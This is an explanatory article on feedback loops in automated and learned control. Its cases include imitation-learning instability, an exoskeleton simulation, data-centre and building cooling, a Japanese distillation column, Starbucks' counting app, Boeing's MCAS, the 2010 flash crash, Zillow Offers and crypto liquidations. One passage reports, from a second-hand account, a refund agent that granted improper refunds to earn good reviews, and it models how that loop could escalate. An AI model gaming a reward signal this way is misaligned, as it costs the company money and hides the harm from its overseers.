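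In these systems, deviations fade both when the controller does nothing and when the expert is in charge, so the instability comes from the imitator. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and demonstrations that don't contain enough information to tell the two apart. Each expert's actions stabilize its own system but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor copy of either expert. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that copies the demonstrations well will make one of the two systems unstable, in effect raising its loop gain from below 1 to at least 1.05.

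The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions and gets no further contact with the system or the expert after the demonstrations. It also assumes a "simple" policy, meaning that its actions depend smoothly on the current state alone and any randomness in them is the same in every state. The result concerns the worst problem in a family built for the purpose, so it doesn't imply that a typical robot's errors grow by 5% a step. Still, in the paper's simulation of one such problem, sending no commands or random ones caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

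Dropping an assumption can remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain copying limits the growth of errors if the expert steadies the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the surrounding states. The cart-and-pole experiment wasn't designed to test that result, but it is consistent with it because the disturbances spread the data. In the simulation, diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, also did better than plain copying, and "action chunking" improved them further. With chunking, the model chooses a sequence of four or eight actions and carries it out without measuring the state in between. Less feedback could help here because the feedback ran through a flawed policy and the system settled down well by itself. In a system that needs constant correction, several steps without measurement could be a serious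 risk.

If a system is unstable to begin with, the worst-case errors grow exponentially for any method that learns only from demonstrations, unless we know something more about the data, such as that they are well spread.

### Freezing the model or letting it learn

Engineers commonly keep a conventional controller running and have a neural network add corrections to its commands, because most would not rely on a learned model alone. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) distinguishes three errors that can arise in such a system.

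The "identification error" comes from collecting training data while a controller is already running. In a house with a working thermostat, the heater runs mostly in cold weather, so a network trained on the records might learn that heaters make houses cold. The "action error" appears when engineers freeze the trained network and start using it, because its corrections take the system through states it didn't train on. If the network keeps learning instead, the best settings shift as the states change, and the "tracking error" is how far the network lags behind those settings.

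Lippi illustrates these errors with a simulated joint of an exoskeleton, a robot that a person wears. The joint's angle $x$, in radians, changes at each step according to

$$x_{k+1} = 1.05\,x_k + 0.15\,x_k^3 + u_k + w_k$$

where $u_k$ is the command and $w_k$ is random noise. The cubed term makes the loop gain depend on the angle. Without control, the joint multiplies a small deviation by 1.05 when it is near zero, but by 2.85 at 2 radians. The conventional controller takes roughly 0.6 off that figure. On its own it can therefore shrink small deviations up to an angle of about 1.1 radians, and beyond that they grow.

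The network trained on 150 steps of gentle movement, with a target that swung 0.3 radians either way. At that size the cubed term is about 1% of the linear one, so the data contained almost no trace of it. Lippi then froze the network and commanded much larger movements from the joint, which diverged in 64 of 100 runs.

In the other 36 runs, which didn't end in disaster, the average squared distance from the intended path was 0.12 with the frozen network and 0.20 with the conventional controller alone. Someone who had seen only a few of these runs would have had reason to keep the network. But the 0.12 doesn't measure how well the frozen network performs overall, because it leaves out nearly two thirds of the runs.

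The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Lippi's view that the 64% confirms the action error. The network began to act at the same time as the joint received a new task, which would have taken the joint into unfamiliar states whatever the network did. The accompanying theorem doesn't explain the divergence either. It is a local result that assumes the conventional controller keeps the joint stable, and it shows that a frozen network with slightly wrong settings will shift the joint's path by a limited amount. Lippi's explanation is that this small shift can carry the joint into a region where the theorem's approximations no longer hold.

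When the network continued to learn during the movement, the average squared distance fell to 0.004. But learning is also a feedback loop with its own gain. Each update changes the network's settings by the learning rate times the slope of the error. Near the best settings, this multiplies the remaining gap by 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature $L$, which measures how quickly the slope changes. If the learning rate exceeds $2/L$, the updates overshoot more and more, for the same reason that the warehouse stock swings more and more widely when $r$ exceeds 2. The average squared distance was 19.3 when the rate was too high and the size of the updates was not limited, and 0.71 when the rate was too low. Both results were worse than using no network.

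Model reference adaptive control, a method that predates deep learning, scored 0.006 on the same joint, almost as good as the best network. It adjusts a few settings in a formula of fixed shape, and engineers can prove that it stays stable for suitable systems. So the benefit in this experiment came mostly from adapting during operation, and it isn't clear that a neural network was needed. One simulated joint is limited evidence for a general rule, and Lippi lists tests on hardware with several joints as future work.

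### Loops through the learning signal

The joint had a great advantage over most business systems because a sensor measured, at every step, how far the joint was from where it should have been. A system that learns from sales or customer ratings depends on a signal that its own earlier actions helped produce.

Suppose a shop's software forecasts each week's demand from the previous week's sales and, to avoid leftovers, orders 5% less than the forecast. Customers want 100 cans a week. The shop stocks 95, sells all of them and records a demand of 95. The next order is for about 90. After ten weeks the shop is selling 60 cans a week, although customers still want 100. The software looks successful in its own records because the shop never has leftovers. Lippi points to a related problem with generative models, which lose variety when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier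 models.

The refund agent in CNBC's report may be another example of a feedback loop, but only if it was seeking good reviews, and just one second-hand account says it was. Știrile ProTV says the agent granted refunds to get good reviews. DigitalToday, a South Korean news site, attributes the case to Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, and doesn't mention reviews. Viswesan blamed unexpected situations interacting with automated decisions, rather than a technical defect.

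If that retelling is right, the formula for loop gain applies to refunds as well. If the review from each improper refund leads the agent to grant, on average, 0.5 more improper refunds, the total is twice the number it would have granted without the reviews. At 0.9, the total is ten times that number, and at 1 or more, the refunds multiply until the agent is paying almost everyone who asks. The reviews would not slow this down, because the cost of the refunds appears in the company's accounts and customers have no reason to mention it.

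This kind of error is also harder to undo than a wrong order. Once someone repairs a label reader, the next order is correct, even if the surplus takes months to sell. An agent that has learned to give money away may keep doing so after the reviews stop, until someone retrains it or clears the record of past cases it learned from.

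## Cases from industry

Few factories and process plants let a learned model adjust equipment without a person's approval. Most rely on two older kinds of automation. A PID controller adjusts a valve or heater using a fixed formula based on the gap between a measurement and its target. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to choose the PID controllers' targets.

Advanced process control (APC) took about 30 years to progress from giving advice to changing plant settings itself, according to IT/OT Insider's *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, an article sponsored by a vendor of industrial AI. In the 1970s, engineers ran simulations that took hours and used the results as background information. By the late 1980s, the software was recommending changes during operation, but most operators overrode them at first. In the 1990s, plants let it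 change settings within narrow limits, and engineers found that the models gradually stopped matching the plant unless someone maintained them. APC now runs day and night on thousands of units, and operators can still override it. The article estimates that most industrial AI so far only observes and predicts, while some is beginning to recommend actions.

Mercangoez, Cortinovis and Dominguez of the engineering company ABB point out in *AI learns to mimic process dynamics* that no algorithm can extract information about an operating condition in which the plant has never run. Plants try hard to avoid dangerous conditions, so their records contain few examples of them for an algorithm to learn from.

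### Cooling data centres and buildings

In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres. Operators learned from the recommendations but found them laborious to carry out, so the companies let the system act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It then chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use among those that satisfied its safety constraints.

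Engineers limited this loop in several ways. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and a local controller checked each command against separate limits before carrying it out. If the system broke a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the old rules at any time. Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, and so gave up some of the possible savings.

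When direct control began, each unit of cooling took 12% less energy than it had historically, and nine months later it took about 30% less. These are the companies' own figures, and a comparison with the past can't separate the software's effect from other changes at the sites. The post describes a system only months old, so it doesn't show whether Google still runs it in that form. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't classify it as confirmed reinforcement learning, which trains a controller to maximise a score, because it may have been predictive control. In either case, a learned model influenced the equipment without a person approving each command.

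In 2021, DeepMind and Google ran a better-documented test with the building-management company Trane, adapting the method to two sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the test, which alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's handwritten rules for about three months at each site. The analysis excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. It saved less in hot weather, when the equipment was near full capacity and the controller had fewer options.

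At each step the controller considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Several neural networks, trained from different random starting points, predicted the energy use of each one and its effect on quantities such as water temperature. The controller removed any combination likely to break a limit and usually chose the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{average predicted energy use} + \alpha \times \text{spread of the predictions}$$

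Here $\alpha$ sets the penalty for disagreement between the networks. If $\alpha$ is 1, a combination predicted to use 400 kW with a spread of 10 scores 410. One predicted to use 380 kW with a spread of 40 scores 420, so the controller rejects it despite the lower prediction. This penalty counteracts the optimiser's curse as long as the networks disagree when they are wrong.

Models may not disagree if their data share a gap. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so the early models learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load and ignored the settings. Their predictions fitted the old records well. But a different number of pumps was an unfamiliar input, and the models in effect wrongly predicted that the number made no difference. Any number a controller chose would have been consistent with that prediction.

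The researchers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with what cooling engineers expected. They fixed it partly by giving the model fewer inputs and partly by training it only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although the rules had produced about ten times as much data. Feedback helped here because the controller's varied actions gave the model a wider range of training data.

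Other problems came from outside the model. Some sensors stuck at one value, and others drifted for months and then jumped when a technician recalibrated them. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but staff noticed some only when they looked closely at the controller's performance or found that it had lost control of the plant. The controller also had to obey 59 limits, which sometimes conflicted and left it no permitted action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that Trane's rules take over when no action is safe. The survey classes the project as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

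### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running public example of a learned model directly controlling a chemical process is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. One of the plant's distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Before the model was introduced, operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and upset this balance, and neither PID control nor advanced process control (APC) had worked.

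Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of an ENEOS chemical plant. Engineers then compared its choices with past and live data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. After that, the controller moved the valves itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met the required standards.

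The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed active throughout the test. Rules limited the controller's actions, and staff could switch it off and return to conventional control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant employee recalls operators phoning to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had no easy way to tell whether these unusual actions were wrong. The test continued without a manual takeover.

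ENEOS formally adopted the controller in 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura said that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

During the first year, the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C and the composition of the raw material changed daily. This is good evidence that the controller handles ordinary disturbances, but weaker evidence that it handles unfamiliar inputs, since the simulator may have covered all those conditions. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could also stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa later reported that a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after a shutdown. The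 two statements may refer to different changes, so it isn't clear how much change a single version handled.

For this column, the closest thing to an unfamiliar condition was a sudden change in the weather. The controller estimated the effect, moved the valves, and used a new level reading to correct any error. The loop did not need to be stopped because the controller's model of the column stayed accurate enough.

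Yokogawa has since applied its approach to gas processing. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several learned controllers operate the acid-gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. In early results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity. The companies were still evaluating the system when the article was published.

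### Better in simulation than in the factory

Training on a simulator can also go wrong without causing an accident. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller for the heating network of a research factory in Germany. The controller decided when to store heat and when to run a boiler and two generators that produce both heat and electricity. The researchers had calibrated the simulator against the real network, and over two days its gas and electricity totals were within 6% of the measured totals.

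| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

The factory's real heating network was unfamiliar to the controller. In both the simulator and the factory, the controller kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second generator. This strategy appeared to work in the simulator, but in the factory the water was too cool more often or by a larger margin. The controller received new temperature readings every three minutes, but it had stopped learning and could not revise its strategy. If the temperature in the buffer tank left its permitted range, the old rules took over until it was back within that range.

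The real-world test lasted only three days, and the two controllers started from different tank temperatures, so the exact gap between their results is uncertain. Lademann and colleagues also note that most studies of reinforcement learning for industrial energy systems test only in simulation. Simulated savings are therefore weak evidence of how these controllers perform on real equipment.

### Starbucks' inventory counts

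In September 2025, Starbucks gave its North American coffee shops an app for counting stock, then withdrew it about nine months later. The app, from NomadGo, used a vision model to count items such as milk and syrup. *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a February Reuters report that the app often miscounted items, confused one with another or missed bottles on the shelf.

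NomadGo had advertised 99% accuracy and counts up to eight times faster than manual ones, according to PYMNTS's *Starbucks Scraps AI Inventory Tool After Counting Errors*. The app's error rate may have been much higher in a crowded storeroom, and the share of items counted correctly is not the same as the share of shops that received the right delivery.

Carl Addison, a shift supervisor in Washington state, told Fortune that the counts affected restocking. If the app counted too many of a product that was running low, the shop didn't receive enough of it. The article says that counting too few also led to short deliveries. This seems to be a mistake, since software that tops up stock to a target would order more after an undercount. The software could still have sent too little of one product if the app had confused it with another.

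Suppose a shop has four bottles of vanilla syrup and wants twelve, but the app reads four bottles of caramel as vanilla. The stock record then shows eight bottles of vanilla, so an order for four is consistent with the record but leaves the shop with eight bottles instead of twelve. The delivery changes what is on the shelf, but the next count can repeat the mistake. Starbucks eventually stopped these repeated errors by going back to a single method of counting.

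Nobody has published what made the app fail. Poor lighting, new packaging and bottles hidden behind other bottles are all plausible causes, but only some would count as unfamiliar inputs. Addison thought accuracy got worse over time, but one supervisor's impression can't establish that for thousands of shops. It is also unclear how many orders went out without a person checking them.

Starbucks said that it tests ideas, listens to employees and makes changes to deliver a more consistent experience. It gave Fortune comments from baristas who welcomed its decision to withdraw the app, one of whom called the idea great but its execution difficult. The company didn't publish figures for missed sales, wasted products or extra working hours. Its comparable US sales rose by 7.1% in the quarter it reported in April 2026, so the errors didn't prevent growth, though they may have slowed it. The case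 is solid evidence that Starbucks withdrew the product, but much weaker evidence that the errors caused serious harm.

### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was an automated response loop with rules that engineers wrote by hand. It contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people: Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Investigators had the flight recorders from both crashes, so the sequence from measurement to action is known in far more detail than for any of the learned systems above.

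MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made its nose rise more readily at high angles. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this only when the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off.

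The final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published in October 2019, describes the logic:

1. MCAS reads one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.
2. If the reading is above a threshold, MCAS moves the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds.
3. If a pilot presses the electric trim switch, which also moves the stabiliser, MCAS stops.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS checks the reading. If it is still too high, MCAS can move the stabiliser by another 2.5 degrees.

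The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics installed a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on the left side. A repair shop had calibrated it wrongly, so it read about 21 degrees too high. At a true angle of 5 degrees, MCAS would receive a reading of about 26. If the wing really were at 26 degrees, it would be stalling or close to it, and lowering the nose would be the right response.

When the nose went down, the true angle of attack and the reading both fell, but the reading stayed 21 degrees too high. For the reading to fall to 10 degrees, for example, the true angle would have had to be minus 11. MCAS therefore kept receiving a false stall warning, and each new command was as consistent with the reading as the first. The rules limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total, because MCAS could start again each time the pilots corrected the trim.

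The Lion Air captain countered the system more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too short to undo the system's stabiliser movements, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the previous evening. They used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor and flew on safely to Jakarta.

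On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed soon after take-off. Ethiopian investigators gave the following times in their preliminary report of April 2019. The stabiliser's position is in units, and a lower number means the stabiliser pushes the nose down more.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | The two sensors begin to disagree. The left one soon reads 74.5 degrees, while the right one never exceeds 15.3. |
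| 8:40:00 | MCAS moves the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. |
| 8:40:12 | The pilots trim it back to 2.4. |
| 8:40:20 | MCAS acts again and moves it to 0.4. |
| 8:40:28 | The pilots trim it back to 2.3. |
| 8:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cut-out switches. |
| 8:40:41 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser doesn't move. |
| 8:43:11 | The pilots make two brief trim inputs, and the stabiliser moves from 2.1 to 2.3. |
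| 8:43:20 | MCAS moves it to 1.0 in about five seconds, and the aircraft pitches down. |

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but they also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The first officer tried to move the stabiliser by hand and reported that it wasn't working. Later electric inputs did move the stabiliser, so someone must have reconnected the motor. This allowed MCAS to act again, and the sensor reading it relied on was still wrong.

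Investigators disagreed about why this sensor failed. In their final report, in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators attributed the failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird strike was more likely and wanted the report to cover the crew's performance in more depth. Both accepted that the false reading caused MCAS to push the nose down.

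According to the KNKT, Boeing's incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction also contributed, because they had made it seem acceptable to rely on a single sensor. The NTSB found in 2019 that when Boeing tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, it left out the sensor failure that could cause the activation and the false warnings that would distract a real crew.

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always counteract it with the control column.

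### Why published accidents are rare

None of the learned systems in this section is known to have injured anyone, partly because few such systems are in direct control and partly because engineers put them where errors can be corrected. A cooling plant or a heating network changes over minutes, so a simpler controller has time to take over, whereas the Cruise car drove on almost immediately.

Governments investigate fatal air crashes and usually publish their findings, but a factory that loses a batch of product can often keep the loss private. The drinks manufacturer with too many cans is still anonymous, and Starbucks deleted its own post about automated counting. Most of the favorable reports about the Japanese column come from the company that sells the controller and from its customer. Luo and colleagues, unusually, describe their system's faults at length.

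Even a complete record of the controller at Yokkaichi would cover only four years. If serious failures occurred at random once every four years on average, a controller would still have a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of running for four years without one. At one failure every 40 years, the chance would be 90%. Four good years are consistent with either rate. The controller also ran with limits, interlocks and operators, so the record doesn't show how it would behave alone.

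Manual control carries risks too. Operators who adjust two valves every 15 minutes must do so 96 times a day, and a tired operator can misjudge any of these adjustments. If the 40% saving in steam is even roughly right, going back to manual control would use much more steam, while nobody has measured the risk of keeping the automation. The case for learned control is weaker where good automatic rules already exist. Learned control saved about a tenth of the energy in Trane's buildings, but in the German factory the old rules kept the water warmer at a slightly lower cost. ENEOS chose not to change its PID and APC loops where they worked well.

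## Cases from finance

Automated systems in finance mostly measure prices and trading volumes, rather than physical quantities like the level in a chemical tank. Prices and volumes result from what people and programs have just done, sometimes including the system's own orders. In three well-known cases, a system treated such a figure as evidence of something it didn't show. During the flash crash of 2010, a selling algorithm in effect took heavy trading as a sign of plentiful buyers. In 2021, the property company Zillow bought thousands of houses based on resale prices that it later stopped expecting to get. In October 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance valued its customers' collateral at prices far below those on other exchanges.

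### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At about 2:40 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May 2010, the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, fell 5% in five minutes, then recovered over the next ten minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares, is the main official account.

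At 2:32 an investment firm had started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in the market. The algorithm used no learned model. Its fixed rule was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

The rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy. It would also have sold slowly on an ordinary day. About 2.4 million E-minis changed hands on an average day earlier that week, according to data in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017). At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and twenty minutes, rather than the roughly twenty minutes it took on 6 May.

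Part of the difference came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold a position for long. They first bought many of the contracts, then resold them, often to each other. According to the CFTC and SEC report, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the market paused, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Every resale counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few of the buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

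The strength of this feedback depends on how often each contract changes hands. If the algorithm sells one extra contract and the buyer keeps it, volume rises by one and the algorithm sells 0.09 more contracts in the next minute. If the contract changes hands $n$ times within the minute, the loop gain is

$$g = 0.09\,n$$

With $n = 5$ the gain is 0.45. With $n = 10$ it is 0.9, which would eventually multiply the algorithm's extra sales by ten. With $n = 12$ or more, the algorithm would keep accelerating by itself. The true value of $n$ that afternoon is uncertain because the fast traders were also passing on contracts from other sellers. Worrying news from Europe had already made trading heavy, so the algorithm would have sped up somewhat even without feedback.

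Meanwhile the buyers were disappearing. The table combines the joint report with later accounts from the exchange, the regulators and Kirilenko and colleagues.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts to sell. Waiting orders to buy E-minis cover fewer than 50,000 contracts, down from about 100,000 that morning. |
| 2:40 | Orders to buy cover about 15,000 contracts. |
| 2:40–2:45 | The price falls about 5%. High-frequency traders sell some 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier. |
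| 2:45:28 | The price drops 12.75 index points, or about 1%, in half a second. Orders to buy cover fewer than 1,050 contracts. The exchange pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies. |
| 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall. |

Duffy (2010), an executive of the exchange's owner, told the US Senate that sales of only 1,100 contracts by several traders caused the half-second drop. The exchange's software then detected that further automatic sell orders were about to push the price down too far and stopped all trades for five seconds. Firms could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction set the price at which trading restarted.

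The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the other 40,000 afterwards, mostly while the price was rising. The same rule did little visible damage once buyers had returned, which suggests that the shortage of buyers mattered at least as much as the rule.

The worst disruption in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Regulators interviewed the firms that normally buy in such conditions. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a paper by an SEC official, reports that many had pulled back because their systems reached risk limits, or because prices were moving so fast that staff suspected faulty data. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later,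 and Berman was struck that buyers across the whole market hadn't put up about $25 million for them.

It is sensible for a firm to stop buying when the price data it receives may be false. But when many firms stop at once, the price falls further and looks even less believable to the firms still buying.

### Disputes about the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, objected to the emphasis on one seller. It pointed out that the firm's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and that the firm accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. More than half of the firm's sales took place as the market rallied. CME also considered the orders a legitimate hedge and said the market's mood had been clear well before the firm placed them.

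These figures are inconclusive. An algorithm that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will fall below 9% of current volume whenever trading accelerates, so a share under 5% doesn't mean it was slowing down. Berman also argued that comparing each sale with the price at that moment misses the point, because the order changed how other firms traded and the effect took several minutes to spread. That is plausible, but the size of such an effect is hard to measure. Even if the order was only a small part of the cause, a rule that ignores price can't respond when buyers disappear.

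The role of high-frequency traders is a separate dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including which account was on each side. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts from their behaviour on the three days before 6 May, then compared, second by second, how the accounts' holdings moved with the price. The pattern didn't change during the crash. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, on 6 May or before. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, far more than the high-frequency traders were ever willing to hold.

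So there is little sign that these programs malfunctioned, but their ordinary behaviour was not very reassuring. On normal days they tended to buy just before the price rose, whereas traditional market makers tend to buy while it is falling. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of slower participants. Berman came to a similar view about the stock market, where 17 such firms had gone from neutral to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45.

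Five years after the crash, the police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. He had been "spoofing", which means placing large orders on one side of the market to give a false impression of interest. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (Greenberg Traurig, 2016). A program that measures supply from the order book would get a wrong estimate from such orders, so this case involves an attack as well as feedback.

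In an order that Sarao accepted, the CFTC found that he had manipulated the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. His manipulation caused no comparable crash on the other days, so it can't have been enough by itself, although it may have done more harm when buyers were already scarce. A US judge sentenced him in January 2020 to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed".

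### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers, launched in 2018 by the American property-listing company Zillow, bought homes, renovated them and resold them. Its loop was much slower than the one in the E-mini market. Zillow made an offer based on a price forecast, bought the home, and learned whether the forecast had been right when it resold the home some months later.

At least part of this loop used a learned model. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's current value, as an opening offer on some homes, and in June it switched the Zestimate to a neural network. It is less clear how the company forecast prices several months ahead.

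Forecasts of this kind depend heavily on how fast prices change. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and will take four months to renovate and sell. It will sell for about $433,000 if prices rise by 2% a month, but only about $408,000 if they rise by 0.5%. A buyer who expects the higher price may pay too much even if prices never fall. US house prices rose unusually fast in early 2021 and then more slowly from the summer.

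In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. The reduction averages about $31,000 per home bought that quarter.

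Zillow also expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not bought yet. It had apparently committed to many of these purchases, since RISMedia (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that 8,200 homes were under contract. If those homes account for most of the expected loss, the loss is about $30,000 a home, nearly the same as before. The contracts were based on what Zillow's managers had believed about prices before they corrected that belief.

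### Was it the algorithm?

Popular accounts often present Zillow Offers as an algorithm that paid too much for houses. Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, partly supported this view when he said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. He and the finance chief wrote in their letter to shareholders, quoted by WRAL TechWire, that Zillow had set out to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", meaning it had hoped to earn a margin on each sale without betting on the direction of prices.

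Zillow may also have overpaid deliberately. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that the company had tried to speed up purchases by offering well above what its algorithms and analysts considered the market value. If so, better forecasts would not have prevented all the losses, because managers were choosing to pay more than the forecasts. The report relied on unnamed insiders, and Zillow has not published figures that separate forecasting errors from the increases managers added. Barton's explanation also deserves some caution, because unpredictable prices are a less embarrassing reason for a loss than a policy of overpaying.

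Zillow Offers had operational problems before it closed. In October, the company stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and blamed a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*. Zillow Group also said that some resales slipped from the third quarter into the fourth because it lacked the capacity to complete them. A house that takes six months to sell instead of three exposes its owner to the market for twice as long, and the company learns of its forecasting errors later, even though the delay doesn't make a forecast wrong on the day it is made.

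Zillow's home-buying business could lose money even if its price forecasts were right on average. Suppose two houses are each worth $400,000, and the software values one at $420,000 and the other at $380,000. If the owners know roughly what their houses are worth, the first will accept an offer at the software's price and the second will refuse. Zillow then buys one house and overpays by $20,000. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the sellers do the selecting. Zillow could have protected itself by bidding lower, but it would have bought fewer homes, and it believed the business would make steady profits only on a large scale.

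Zillow closed its home buying business partly because operating at that scale would have required too much capital and produced a poor return, according to the company's statement in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. The forecasts failed to keep up with the market in 2021. But the evidence doesn't support blaming the model alone, because Zillow chose how many homes to buy and may have raised the offers itself, and its renovation crews couldn't keep pace.

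### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges let customers bet on prices with borrowed money. A customer deposits collateral, and if its value falls below a required minimum, the exchange's software automatically closes the bet, which is called a liquidation. Closing a bet that bitcoin will rise means selling, which lowers the price and can push the next customer below the minimum. The software applies a formula rather than a learned model.

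On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened 100% tariffs on Chinese goods, and this loop started on exchanges around the world. By the next day it had closed bets worth over $19 billion, the largest such event on record. Weiss (2025) reported this total in *Crypto markets rebound after $19 billion wipeout leaves traders reeling*. Other outlets gave the same figure, but this is weak confirmation because most of them rely on the same data firm, CoinGlass. The total measures the full size of the bets, not customers' losses. Someone who put up $100,000 to hold $1 million of bitcoin adds $1 million to the total but may have lost only the $100,000.

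Binance, the largest exchange, had a second loop. It accepted three unusual tokens as collateral: USDe, which should be worth about a dollar, and WBETH and BNSOL, which represent interest-earning holdings of the cryptocurrencies ether and solana. Binance priced all three from trades on its own platform. When buyers there withdrew, USDe fell to $0.6567 on Binance but stayed above $0.90 elsewhere, as YQ of the blockchain company AltLayer noted.

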